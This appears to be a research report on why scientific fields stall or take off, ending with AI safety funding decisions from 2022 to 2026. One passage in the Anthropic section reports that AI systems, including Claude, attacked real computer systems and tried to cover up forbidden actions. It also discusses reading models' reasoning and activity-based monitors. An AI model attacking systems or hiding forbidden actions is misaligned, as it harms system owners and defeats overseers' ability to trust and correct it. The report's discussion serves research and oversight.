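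A more serious limitation for studying decline is that Bettencourt and Kaiser, like Citron and Way, never remove a link between coauthors. Two people who wrote one paper together in 1993 still count as connected decades later, so a field could keep its giant component even after everyone had left.

*Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (2010) covers two areas of physics that were past their 1990s heyday: the growth of fractal surfaces, and self-organised criticality, the study of systems that drift towards a state where small disturbances can set off large avalanches. Both still had a steady flow of papers and newcomers, but once the researchers removed old co-authorship links, the largest cluster in each held less than 1 percent of the authors.

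This is the closest these studies come to measuring a stall. Counts of papers or new authors would have shown nothing wrong, but the newcomers were no longer joining a connected community. Two cases from physics are too few to establish how common this is. Anyone with a list of papers could run the same check on another field.

### A curve that fits too much

Singh and colleagues' single curve of rise and decline may be less useful for recognising a dying field than it seems, because it is known to fit only 66 (38 percent) of the 175 arXiv fields they started with. They tried the curve only on fields with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and a peak at least three years from either end of the data, which excluded most of the rest.

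The curve is a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians also use for extreme events such as floods. If *p* is the time of the peak and *b* is the curve's width in years, then a field's share of all papers at time *t* is proportional to

(1/*b*) × e^(−*x*) × e^(−e^(−*x*)), where *x* = (*t* − *p*)/*b*

The share rises quickly and falls slowly. The table shows a field with a width of five years. The last column converts its share into a number of papers, allowing for the total on arXiv doubling every six years.

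| Years from peak share | Share of all papers (peak = 100) | Number of papers (peak year = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 49 | 27 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 69 | 123 |
| 10 | 32 | 102 |
| 15 | 13 | 73 |

Ten years after the peak, the field's share has fallen by two-thirds but it publishes slightly more papers than it did at the peak.

When the curve is about 8.7 years wide, the share ends up falling just slowly enough for the number of papers to hold steady. The number eventually falls if the curve is narrower and keeps growing forever if it is wider. So a curve can fit well whether the field is shrinking, has stopped growing, or is still growing.

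The width separates these three cases but can't explain them. A field's share also falls when other fields grow faster. Over the period Singh and colleagues studied, activity on arXiv shifted from high-energy physics towards computer science, which would have reduced a physics field's share even if the field had lost no members. Their examples of fields past their peak include combinatorics and materials science, neither of which is in danger of disappearing.

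The selection rules also exclude the histories most relevant to this report. A field that stalls and revives, as neural networks did, has two peaks, and a field that is still growing hasn't peaked. Requiring one completed peak guaranteed that every field in the analysis would rise and fall. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to single peaks as a limitation and suggest combining several curves to handle repeated waves of interest.

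Their description of early fields is more useful. Early papers averaged two authors, compared with 4.5 in late decline, and combined more distant subjects. Early authors were also much less advanced in their careers, which agrees with what happened to Feynman diagrams. These averages cover only authors who had registered a personal identifier, a small and possibly unrepresentative group.

In *Trends in condensed matter physics*, Attaccalite and Barland (2012) offer a simple explanation for the slow fall. They treat a topic as a limited stock of discoveries that researchers use up, as a population uses up its food. Their model fits topics such as spin glasses and quasicrystals, but not silicon or density functional theory (a method for calculating the properties of materials), which both kept growing. They suggest that a scientific "bubble" might decay differently from a sound field, but don't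 test this.

### Collapse in biomedicine

In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (2025), Kang, Danziger and colleagues looked for such bubbles in 28,504 biomedical subfields containing nearly 1.9 million papers. They built each subfield from one paper by an eminent scientist and the papers that the PubMed database lists as similar to it.

Their main measure is how far a subfield's ideas spread beyond the people who produced them. It works as follows:

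1. A program places every paper on a "social" map, where papers are close together if their authors belong to the same circle of collaborators.
2. Each year, the researchers find the papers from that year and the year before that cite the subfield.
3. They calculate the average distance on the map between the citing papers and the papers they cite.

A subfield with thousands of citations can still score low if most come from its authors' collaborators. A similar map, based on subject headings instead of authors, shows whether the ideas have spread to other topics.

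In this study, a subfield collapses when its yearly citations drop unusually far in two years. The two-year change must be at least 2.64 standard deviations below the subfield's average, a cutoff met by only the most extreme 0.5 percent of all changes, and the subfield's later changes must also be below its average. If a subfield normally gains 10 citations over two years, with a standard deviation of 40, it would have to lose about 96 to meet the cutoff. By this definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed, or about 16 percent.

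Kang and colleagues compared subfields whose social spread was one standard deviation below average with those one standard deviation above. After allowing for age, size, earlier citations and several other factors, the odds of collapse were 74 percent higher in the low-spread group, with a wide plausible range of 44 to 111 percent. Spread between topics was also associated with collapse, but less strongly.

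Even among the tenth of subfields with the lowest social spread, most had not collapsed by age 20. The collapse rate in this group was 22.5 percent, compared with 9.1 percent in the tenth with the highest spread. Kang and colleagues also accept that small, dense groups may be necessary to start risky projects, so a funder who dropped every such group would lose a lot of good work.

Their clearest example of a bubble is research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells. A 2002 paper from Piero Anversa's group received 55 percent of its citations in its first five years, and the groups citing it did not become more distant over time. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the group's results, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and an affiliated hospital recommended retracting more than 30 of the group's papers because of falsified or fabricated data. By contrast, a 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy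 received only 12 percent of its citations in the first five years, but increasingly distant groups cited it, and the work led to a Nobel Prize.

A collapse in citations doesn't prove that a subfield deserved to end. In the heart research, the scandal hurt people who had studied regeneration with more rigorous methods and found effects that others could reproduce.

Papers in more than 80 percent of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six by the end of 2019. New grants had peaked about seven years before the collapse, and if the earlier trend had continued, they would have reached zero three years after it. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a lag, in which funding continues for research that other scientists consider less relevant. That is surely right for some subfields, but in others the grants may have paid for sound work that had gone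 out of fashion. The study doesn't distinguish between the two.

### When a leading scientist dies

Kang and colleagues measured an association, and something else could cause both low spread and collapse. Economists have tried to get closer to causes by studying sudden shocks. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the subfields of 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. They compared 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. (Kang and colleagues reused this project's subfields, so the two studies share any faults in how it drew their boundaries.)

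After a scientist's death, the number of papers by their collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Total output rose by about 5 percent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The additional papers came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the scientist's established rivals. They were also unusually influential, with the number of non-collaborator papers in the top 1 percent for citations rising by about 38 percent.

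The researchers found little sign that the scientists had used formal power to keep people out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel. They think outsiders didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter a field when the surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled much of the funding, but these differences were often too small to be statistically reliable.

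The overall result depends heavily on the share of papers that collaborators were writing. They wrote only about 11 percent of the papers in these subfields, so the drop in their output was easy to make up. In a young field, the founder's collaborators might write 80 percent. If the same percentage changes applied, total output would fall by about 15 percent.

Even that may be too optimistic, because American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members who might move into a vacant subfield. The newcomers didn't increase their total output, which suggests they dropped other work to move. Very few people could have made such a move into Rosenblatt's perceptrons or von Foerster's cybernetics. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results outside the life sciences, and say that a dominant leader might help a new field by getting people to share assumptions and methods.

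### Restrictions and gaps in funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) studied how this limit affected American research. The think tank ITIF (2012) reports the paper's estimate that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the limit.

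Furman and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper that the policy allowed the first federal funding for this kind of research, so ITIF is wrong to describe it as a ban on federal funding. The shortfall was therefore growth that didn't happen, rather than a sudden loss of funding like the one that hit Edinburgh's robotics group in 1973. Estimates of its size depend on a judgement about how fast the field would have grown without the restrictions.

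The effect on who did the research may be more relevant to small fields. After 2003, scientists at elite American institutions and those with foreign partners drove the country's work on these cells, plausibly because they could turn to other money, equipment or cell lines. A restriction can spare the best-connected groups and still remove the smaller ones where many students would have trained.

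The most direct evidence on interrupted funding comes from American biomedical laboratories. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham et al., 2024) examines what happened to staff when the National Institutes of Health was late in renewing a laboratory's R01, the agency's main type of research grant. In laboratories with only one R01, spending collapsed until the renewal arrived, and the delay hurt people's jobs and earnings. In laboratories with several, spending fell modestly and the estimated effect on staff was zero, with a small margin of error.

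Funding gaps of more than 90 days were no more harmful than shorter ones. The researchers conclude that universities fail to cover even brief interruptions. They also note that laboratory staff seldom know in advance when their funding will return, or whether it will. People who depend on that income can't wait to find out, so much of the damage may happen in the first few weeks.

Tham and colleagues studied grant delays, and a cancelled grant could well be worse. The laboratories they studied also belonged to universities with other sources of income, in a discipline with a very large job market. If those laboratories couldn't keep their staff through a short gap in funding, a small independent research group probably can't either.

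### Applying the results to fifty people

The result about funding gaps probably carries over best to small fields, because it concerns individual laboratories and doesn't depend on the size of the field. But losing the same number of people harms a small field more than a large one. Suppose ten people leave a field of fifty because a grant is late, and the remaining members attract one recruit a year for every ten of them. Even if nobody else left, the field would need more than two years to get back to fifty.

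The findings on scientists' deaths apply only partly to small fields. Collaborators would probably publish less there too, but there is much less reason to expect outsiders to replace them. A funder hoping a founder's departure will renew a field of fifty people should first check whether any outsiders want to join.

Curves of a field's rise and fall are nearly useless at this scale. If 50 people publish 40 papers in a typical year, chance alone will often move the total up or down by six or more. A drop to 30 could mean that several people have left, or that a few papers were late. Kang and colleagues' index has a similar problem, since it relies on comparisons with thousands of other subfields, and a new field's first readers are nearly always its members' friends. It would still be useful to check whether anyone outside that circle had used the work after ten years.

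The giant component is no use as a target, because a single paper with 26 authors would create one in a field of fifty. But the coauthorship network is easy to draw for so few people. If links older than about five years were left out, the drawing would show which groups still work together and whose departure would split the field in two.

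## What separated stalled fields from those that took off

Suppose 100 young fields start, 20 take off, and 16 of those 20 had a private patron. Someone who studies only the successes could easily conclude that a patron is close to essential. But if 64 of the 80 failures had one too, patrons made no difference:

| | Took off | Failed | Share that took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private patron | 16 | 64 | 20% |
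| No private patron | 4 | 16 | 20% |

Survivorship bias means drawing lessons from successes alone because failures left fewer records. A field that never had a society or a journal has no archive or anniversary issue. Its members move to other subjects and may redescribe their old work to fit, as Widrow's group did when it changed what "adaline" stood for.

Historians have done little research on how fields dissolve. At the July 2026 meeting of the History of Science Society and its European counterpart in Edinburgh, one speaker argued in *Unbecoming Science* that historians are "good at origin stories" but know surprisingly little about how a science's journals, societies and departments dissolve. A research network called SciEnds has started collecting case studies.

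The failures people remember are an unrepresentative sample, because quarrels make good stories. Suppose that 20 of 100 young fields succeed, and that a fifth of all the fields have a public fight with established scientists, which has no effect on their chances. Then 4 of the successes and 16 of the 80 failures had a fight. If historians have heard of half the failures that had a fight but only one in 16 of the rest, they know of 12 failures, 8 of which had a fight. Hostility will seem to cause failure, because two-thirds of the known failures had a fight, compared with a fifth of the successes. The organisers of the University of Oxford's *How Sciences End* conference seem to have had this bias in mind when they invited work on sciences that dissipated as people and resources moved elsewhere, as well as on those that others dismissed as pseudoscience.

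### How long ten technologies took

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including two that failed, and Snodin wrote up the study in 2021. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. This is close to the idea of critical mass.

Eight fields took off, after a median of 18 years of deliberate work. Genetic circuits, in which biologists build control systems out of genes, took 5 years, and clean meat, grown from animal cells, took 63. The other six took 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26 years. The two failures were atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular manufacturing, and a programme to repair the damage of ageing. One had been going for 31 years and the other for 40.

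The median of 18 years covers only the fields that succeeded. Of all ten fields, five were self-sustaining by year 19 and seven by year 26, while the eighth, clean meat, took 63 years. Snodin also estimated a mean of 31 years for all ten, using a standard method for incomplete histories. But because the longest history in the data ended in success, the method in effect treats both failures as if they will succeed by year 63. Snodin warns against using the mean as a forecast.

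Snodin and Kinniment recorded whether each of 29 factors was present in each year, usually from 1920 to 2020. Before they became self-sustaining, all eight successes had more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted a real chance of failure. Both failures also had such funding for a decade or more.

Two factors did separate the groups. When they became self-sustaining, all eight successful fields had early prototypes and faced no notable pushback from mainstream scientists. The two failed fields had no prototypes and faced pushback.

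Snodin acknowledges that this is weak evidence. The pair found it hard to identify failed fields, and probably knew of these two failed fields through futurist circles, where people like very ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists dislike. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field and often recorded "no" when they found no evidence of a factor, so a poorly documented field may appear to have lacked factors it had. The same person also recorded a field's factors and chose the year it became self-sustaining.

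Comparing a stalled field with a similar one that took off avoids some of these problems, since the two may share a period, a subject or a funder.

### Information theory and cybernetics

Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948, the same year Wiener published *Cybernetics*. Shannon ignored what messages mean and measured only the uncertainty they remove. If an outcome has probability *p*, learning that it happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, and the average over all outcomes is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*).

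A fair coin gives 1 bit per flip, and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time gives 0.469 bits. A good code can therefore record 1,000 flips of the second coin in about 469 binary digits, and on average no code can do better.

The theory sets a similar limit for noisy lines. If a telephone line reverses one digit in ten at random, an engineer could send every digit three times and take a majority vote. This delivers about 333 message digits for every 1,000 sent, with 2.8 percent of them wrong. Shannon proved that some code can deliver almost 531 per 1,000, with as few errors as anyone likes. He didn't explain how to build a practical one, but engineers now knew how far they were from the limit and could show one another when they got closer.

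Wiener's general theory had no such number. In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), a review of Ronald Kline's history of cybernetics, David Auerbach argues that information theory lasted chiefly because it remained a technical framework, while the legacy of cybernetics isn't tied to any particular set of equations. Kline himself gives more weight to the founders' deaths and the less sympathetic generation that took over. His explanation is true but incomplete, because information theory also lost its founding generation.

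Shannon also resisted attempts to broaden the theory. In a 1956 editorial he complained that it had become "something of a scientific bandwagon". The drawback of this restraint was that information theory has had much less influence on biology and robotics, the subjects Wiener cared about most.

### DNA nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing

The chemist Ned Seeman started working on DNA nanotechnology around the time Drexler published his 1981 paper. In DNA, the letter A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so a chemist who chooses the letters also chooses which strands will stick together. Four strands can form a cross. In nature the crossing point slides because the arms have matching sequences. Seeman chose sequences without this match, so the crossing point stayed put and could serve as the corner of a larger structure. By 1991 his group had joined such corners into a molecule with the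 edges of a cube.

Neither the cube nor most of what Seeman made for 20 years had any practical use. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, describe him as a "lone champion" who kept finding new techniques and structures until the early 2000s, when the tools were good enough for results that drew in many other groups. They date the field's independence to 2001.

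Drexler promoted his ideas as persistently as Seeman did, and they got far more publicity. But his supporters had no equivalent of Seeman's cross, a small working structure that other laboratories could copy and extend. The first stage of Drexler's plan was close to Seeman's approach, except that it called for proteins, whose behaviour was much harder to predict than DNA's.

Differences in funding complicate the comparison. Snodin and Kinniment chose 2001 partly because the US National Nanotechnology Initiative had just begun, and that programme favoured self-assembly over Drexler's machines. But Seeman already had two decades of results when it started. Recent experiments that place carbon atoms on silicon might well count as the early prototype that molecular manufacturing lacked in 2020. If other laboratories take up this work, that would be some evidence that the lack of a prototype was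 what held the field back.

### Bioethics and machine ethics

Bioethics was in demand at medical schools and hospitals, even though it had no prototype or theorem. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent did. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. In 1983, 4.3 percent of large hospitals in a national survey had one, and two years later 60 percent of hospitals did. From 1988, the standards of the main hospital accrediting body required a committee or something equivalent.

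Muehlhauser estimates that $10 to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, played a major part in this. He thinks, but isn't sure, that the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists. He also says the funders "got lucky" in how much their ordinary methods achieved.

A history by Robert Baker, which Muehlhauser finds compelling, explains why American bioethics was lucky. From 1903 through the 1970s, the American Medical Association left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. When heart transplants and research scandals forced judges and officials to look for guidance, organised medicine had little to offer, but the theologians and philosophers at the new centres could provide it. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists remained secondary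 advisers. Doctors there faced the same new technologies, so this comparison is better evidence than most of the others here.

Machine ethicists had no such opening. The AI companies that later had to decide how chatbots should behave had their own staff and methods. More money in 2005 would surely have produced more than 48 machines, but it's doubtful that anyone would have had to use them.

Bioethicists never agreed on a test of who was right, either, but they had a widely used textbook with four principles: autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good. A committee of doctors, nurses and lawyers could use these principles to discuss a case without settling any deeper question. That may be enough of a shared method for a field that gives advice.

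### Molecular biology and Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 to 1955 and wanted to bring the methods of physics into biology. From 1933 he gave priority to the work he later named molecular biology. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors and so not a neutral source, credits the foundation with establishing that field almost singlehandedly. Historians also consider Weaver's support important.

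Weaver also backed Nicolas Rashevsky, a Ukrainian-born physicist who wanted to explain biology mathematically, as physicists had explained the atom. Abraham (2004) tells the story from the foundation's archives in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*.

Rashevsky's theory of cell division started with a drop of liquid that absorbs food through its surface and uses it up throughout its volume. If the drop has radius *r*, and the food has concentration *n*₀ outside and *n* inside, then:

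- food enters at a rate of 4π*r*²*h*(*n*₀ − *n*), where *h* measures how easily it crosses the surface
- the drop uses food at a rate of (4/3)π*r*³*qn*, where *q* measures how fast the reaction runs

When the two rates balance, *n* = *n*₀ / (1 + *qr*/3*h*). The concentration inside falls as the drop grows and reaches half the outside level when *r* = 3*h*/*q*. Rashevsky added further forces and assumptions to calculate the size at which the drop must split in two.

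The physiologist Ralph Lillie, who helped bring Rashevsky to Chicago, compared cells to drops, as Rashevsky did. But Lillie put sea urchin eggs in diluted seawater and counted how many burst. Rashevsky's papers on cell division didn't describe any particular cell. At a 1936 meeting, Harry Grundfest pointed out that a constant in Rashevsky's formula for the speed of a nerve impulse would vary with the stimulus and the equipment. That year Rashevsky wrote that the interest of his subject lay partly in its "internal logical consistency and beauty", not only in how many facts it explained.

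Rashevsky had more institutional support than most founders of a field. The University of Chicago made him an assistant professor in 1935 and a full professor by 1946. He had a journal by 1939, and from 1947 he ran an independent Committee on Mathematical Biology. Even so, in 1950 Weaver guessed that of 20 well-informed scientists, 15 would want the work to continue but only about five would be very confident of its success.

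Rashevsky's group then lost funding. Weaver declined to renew the foundation's support in 1951, partly because other funders had arrived. By one student's account, Congress's Un-American Activities Committee accused several of Rashevsky's staff of communist sympathies, and he refused to dismiss them. The university cut his budget, the National Institutes of Health didn't renew two grants, and his full-time staff fell from seven to three. The dean denied that the cuts were excessive. Rashevsky eventually rebuilt the group, then resigned in 1964 when the university chose his successor without consulting him.

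Abraham blames the resistance Rashevsky met mainly on his lack of contact with experiments. The best evidence for this is that other mathematicians did well in biology at the same time. Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright also began with unrealistically simple cases, but naturalists could check their models of how genes spread against wild populations. Molecular biologists had X-ray diffraction and other instruments that let one laboratory test another's claims. The Rockefeller Archive Center lists this reliance on precise technology among the reasons molecular biology suited the Rockefeller Foundation.

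Weaver supported both lines of work, but never equally, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Rashevsky also did not entirely fail. By 2004 more than 30 centres in four countries specialised in mathematical biology, his journal was still being published under a slightly different name, and there was a society set up in his memory. However, many people in the field wanted no association with his theories.

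### Five explanations

The table compares these fields with the seven cases of decline or slow growth. The entries are rough judgements. "Premature" means that nobody could yet show that the main claim was right, and "none known" may only mean that the histories don't mention any.

| Case | Funding cliff | Shared method | Institutional home | Hostile neighbours | Central claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
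| Cybernetics | 1970s | Not for the general theory | Few posts | Some | Premature | Dissolved, mostly absorbed |
| Perceptrons | After the halt | For one layer only | No | Yes | Premature | Halted, later revived |
| British AI | 1973 | Partly | Yes | Some | Premature | Stalled, later revived |
| Molecular manufacturing | None known | No | No | Yes | Premature | Stalled |
| Artificial life | None known | Partly | Society and journal | Few | Premature | Small but stable |
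| Machine ethics | None known | No | No | Some | Premature | Partly absorbed |
| Agent foundations | 2024 | Proofs only | Lost in 2024 | Few | Premature | Probably stalled |
| Rashevsky's biophysics | 1950s | No | Yes | Some | Premature | Stalled, while the wider field grew |
| Information theory | None known | Yes | Within engineering | Few | Sound | Took off |
| DNA nanotechnology | None known | Yes | Within chemistry | None known | Sound | Took off |
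| Bioethics | None known | Partly | Yes | Some | Not a factual claim | Took off |
| Molecular biology | None known | Yes | Yes | None known | Sound | Took off |

Sudden funding cuts explain when some fields shrank better than they explain why those fields were weak. Artificial life, machine ethics and molecular manufacturing never had such a cut and still didn't take off. RNA vaccine research survived a similar loss of support in the mid-1990s, when deadly side effects in animals convinced many people that it was a dead end and not worth funding. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman worked on the problem for about a decade and published a solution in 2005. The field recovered because it had a definite problem that researchers could solve by experiment.

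An institutional home seems to help a field last more than it helps it grow. Rashevsky had one for decades without winning over biologists, though it trained students and kept a journal running for others to use. Information theory and DNA nanotechnology did well in other disciplines' departments. This arrangement works when the host discipline values the field's results, and artificial life has had more trouble meeting that condition.

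The effect of hostility from neighbouring fields is harder to assess, partly because of the bias towards famous quarrels. According to *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, another review of Kline's book, John McCarthy said that he and his colleagues invented the term "artificial intelligence" to distinguish their work from cybernetics. That must have drawn some recruits away from cybernetics. But bioethics succeeded even though many doctors resented bioethicists, and hardly anyone attacked artificial life. Hostility may also be partly a result of failure, since critics tend to go quiet once a field has something that works.

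The table labels every stalled field premature, but that may explain little, because it is easy to call a claim premature after its supporters have failed. A false central claim should end a field, as it ended polywater, but a field can survive a premature one. For example, Snodin and Kinniment judge that fusion research was self-sustaining by 1955, decades before anyone could hope to sell electricity from it. Governments paid for it because they feared falling behind rivals, and researchers could build machines that produced some fusion, though far too little, and then try to improve them.

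The lack of a shared method is the explanation that best fits the pairs. Information theory, DNA nanotechnology and molecular biology each had a shared method, while their stalled counterparts had none or had one for only part of their programme. Bioethics fits less well and probably owed its growth more to outside demand. Fusion and RNA vaccines suggest, slightly more broadly, that a field can survive having a distant goal if outsiders can see it reach nearer ones.

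### What twelve cases can establish

Rashevsky's career shows that a patron, a journal and a permanent post don't guarantee that a field will grow, and fusion research shows that a distant goal doesn't prevent growth. These conclusions don't depend on how the cases were chosen, because a single counterexample can refute a simple rule.

Claims about what usually matters are much weaker. Suppose half of all fields have some irrelevant factor. In a matched pair, there is a one in four chance that the field that took off has it and the stalled field doesn't. The chance of seeing this pattern in at least three pairs out of four is about 5 percent. But with five irrelevant factors, the chance that at least one shows it that often is about 23 percent. A shared method fits the pattern in three pairs and arguably half of the fourth, so luck could account for it.

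The real odds are worse, because the people who pick the pairs and decide whether a field had a method or had it only "partly" already know how the fields turned out. A fairer test would list fields that are young now and record the factors before anyone knows the outcome. If Snodin's median is any guide, it would take about 18 years to get results for half of the successes, without counting the failures.

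## When funders rescue or wind down an AI safety agenda, 2022 to 2026

A funder deciding whether to rescue a struggling group can't wait 18 years for better evidence. Since 2022, several AI safety groups have lost their backing, and two leading laboratories have turned away from research agendas they once favoured. The causes ranged from the collapse of a cryptocurrency exchange to a disappointing experiment, and anyone considering a rescue should look at the cause first.

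### Losses unrelated to the research

The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from the exchange FTX. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns*. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's whole team resigned. Fortune (2022) reported that they believed the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants.

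Groups that had already received FTX money were also at risk, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes make recipients return it. The American Bankruptcy Institute relayed a Reuters report that some grantees were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. Eight days after the bankruptcy, the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, announced in its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) that it had declined its FTX funding.

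Because the collapse was not evidence against any grantee's work, these groups are better candidates for rescue than a group whose funder has studied its results and lost interest.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues did early work on risks from advanced AI, closed in April 2024. By the institute's account, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. A larger donation would hardly have helped because FHI could not raise money or hire, so a donor who wanted to save the work would have had to find the staff another employer.

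### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's 2025 decision did depend on results. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites another model's internal activity as a short list of active features, in the hope that each feature matches one recognisable concept. The method was popular, and most of the work the 2025 Shallow Review listed under sparse coding used it or something close to it.

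Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. They compared them with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, much as a response unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron did with its inputs. The probes performed better and needed little computation. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment".

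Other tests mostly support the decision. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind study, so this evidence isn't fully independent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test in which they knew the true features in advance, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them, though the method may do better on real models.

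Sparse autoencoders remained in use elsewhere. Researchers at OpenAI took 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a misaligned model and used the method to look for the features that differed most between them. Many of the top 100 were obviously connected to bad behaviour, with associated words such as "fraudulent" and "hacker". Researchers can only train a probe for something they have already thought of, so sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding out what to probe for.

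DeepMind's researchers kept their jobs, so the decision was easy to reverse. They also became more sceptical of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven co-authors published in December 2025, describes a move from such attempts to problems where experiments give quick feedback.

### Anthropic's move away from full explanation

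Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think.

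Much of the argument concerns urgency. Developers often watch for trouble by reading a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without it than earlier Claude models could. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Explaining a model completely had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already used monitors based on this method, though Lindsey didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

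Just before this announcement, in October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that a major obstacle to fully explaining networks had never existed. Many researchers believed that networks fold unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued that the field had misread such evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that early model had been easy to interpret. Cammarata reported that 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret in a version with ordinary design improvements, the same size and the same training data.

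Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to explain networks in a different way, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Readable neurons are also only a start, because researchers could understand each one and still not know what the whole network will do.

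If Cammarata is right, one of the agenda's largest supporters cut back just as the work was getting easier. Even then, the change would be defensible, because a team that has to investigate real attacks this year has a strong reason to postpone research that might produce results in ten years.

### Who pays for theory

Theoretical work still has funding despite the closing of MIRI's team. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. The Alignment Project says its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and CIFAR, the Canadian institute that funded Hinton's neural network programme. Its call for proposals, reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, lists its priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information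 theory and cryptography.

The largest single commitment went to Resolution, a new non-profit formerly called Sequent. In July 2026 it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving for rigorous research on alignment. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the funder's biggest grant for technical AI safety. Resolution's founding team came from the UK institute's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of statistical theory to alignment. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

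Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and on formal verification, according to its *Funded projects*. Cryptographers and others have also founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) to develop precise definitions of safety and designs that provably meet them.

Little of this money pays for agent foundations as MIRI practised it, but theorists can apply for it. They then share a risk with other grantees, because the funding may depend on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of safety money depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading laboratories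 lost 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspected that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn had much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter thought such a crash might be tolerable, because safety funding would matter less if AI had slowed down.

The conditions for continuing a grant may not test whether the research is working. Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $108 million outright and made the other $52 million depend on hiring and on its computing needs. Those are sensible conditions for expansion, but a group could meet both while its theory made no progress. ARC has come closer to setting a stopping rule. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its new executive director, Paul Christiano, calls its central bet falsifiable and sees a significant probability that, if the bet is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

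### The cases for rescue and closure

The best argument for rescuing a group is that its people leave quickly and are slow to return. American biomedical laboratories with a single grant couldn't keep their staff through even a short gap in funding. British AI researchers waited about nine years for new money after the Lighthill report, and by then many of those at Edinburgh had left the country. Their papers contained some of what they knew, but papers seldom describe the approaches that failed.

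Christiano adds an AI-specific argument for treating theoretical research as a backup plan and doing the slow thinking in advance. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he expects many of them to fail together. Developers might then have months or years to find another approach in the middle of a crisis. He gives ARC only about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, but he thinks success would be valuable enough to justify the attempt.

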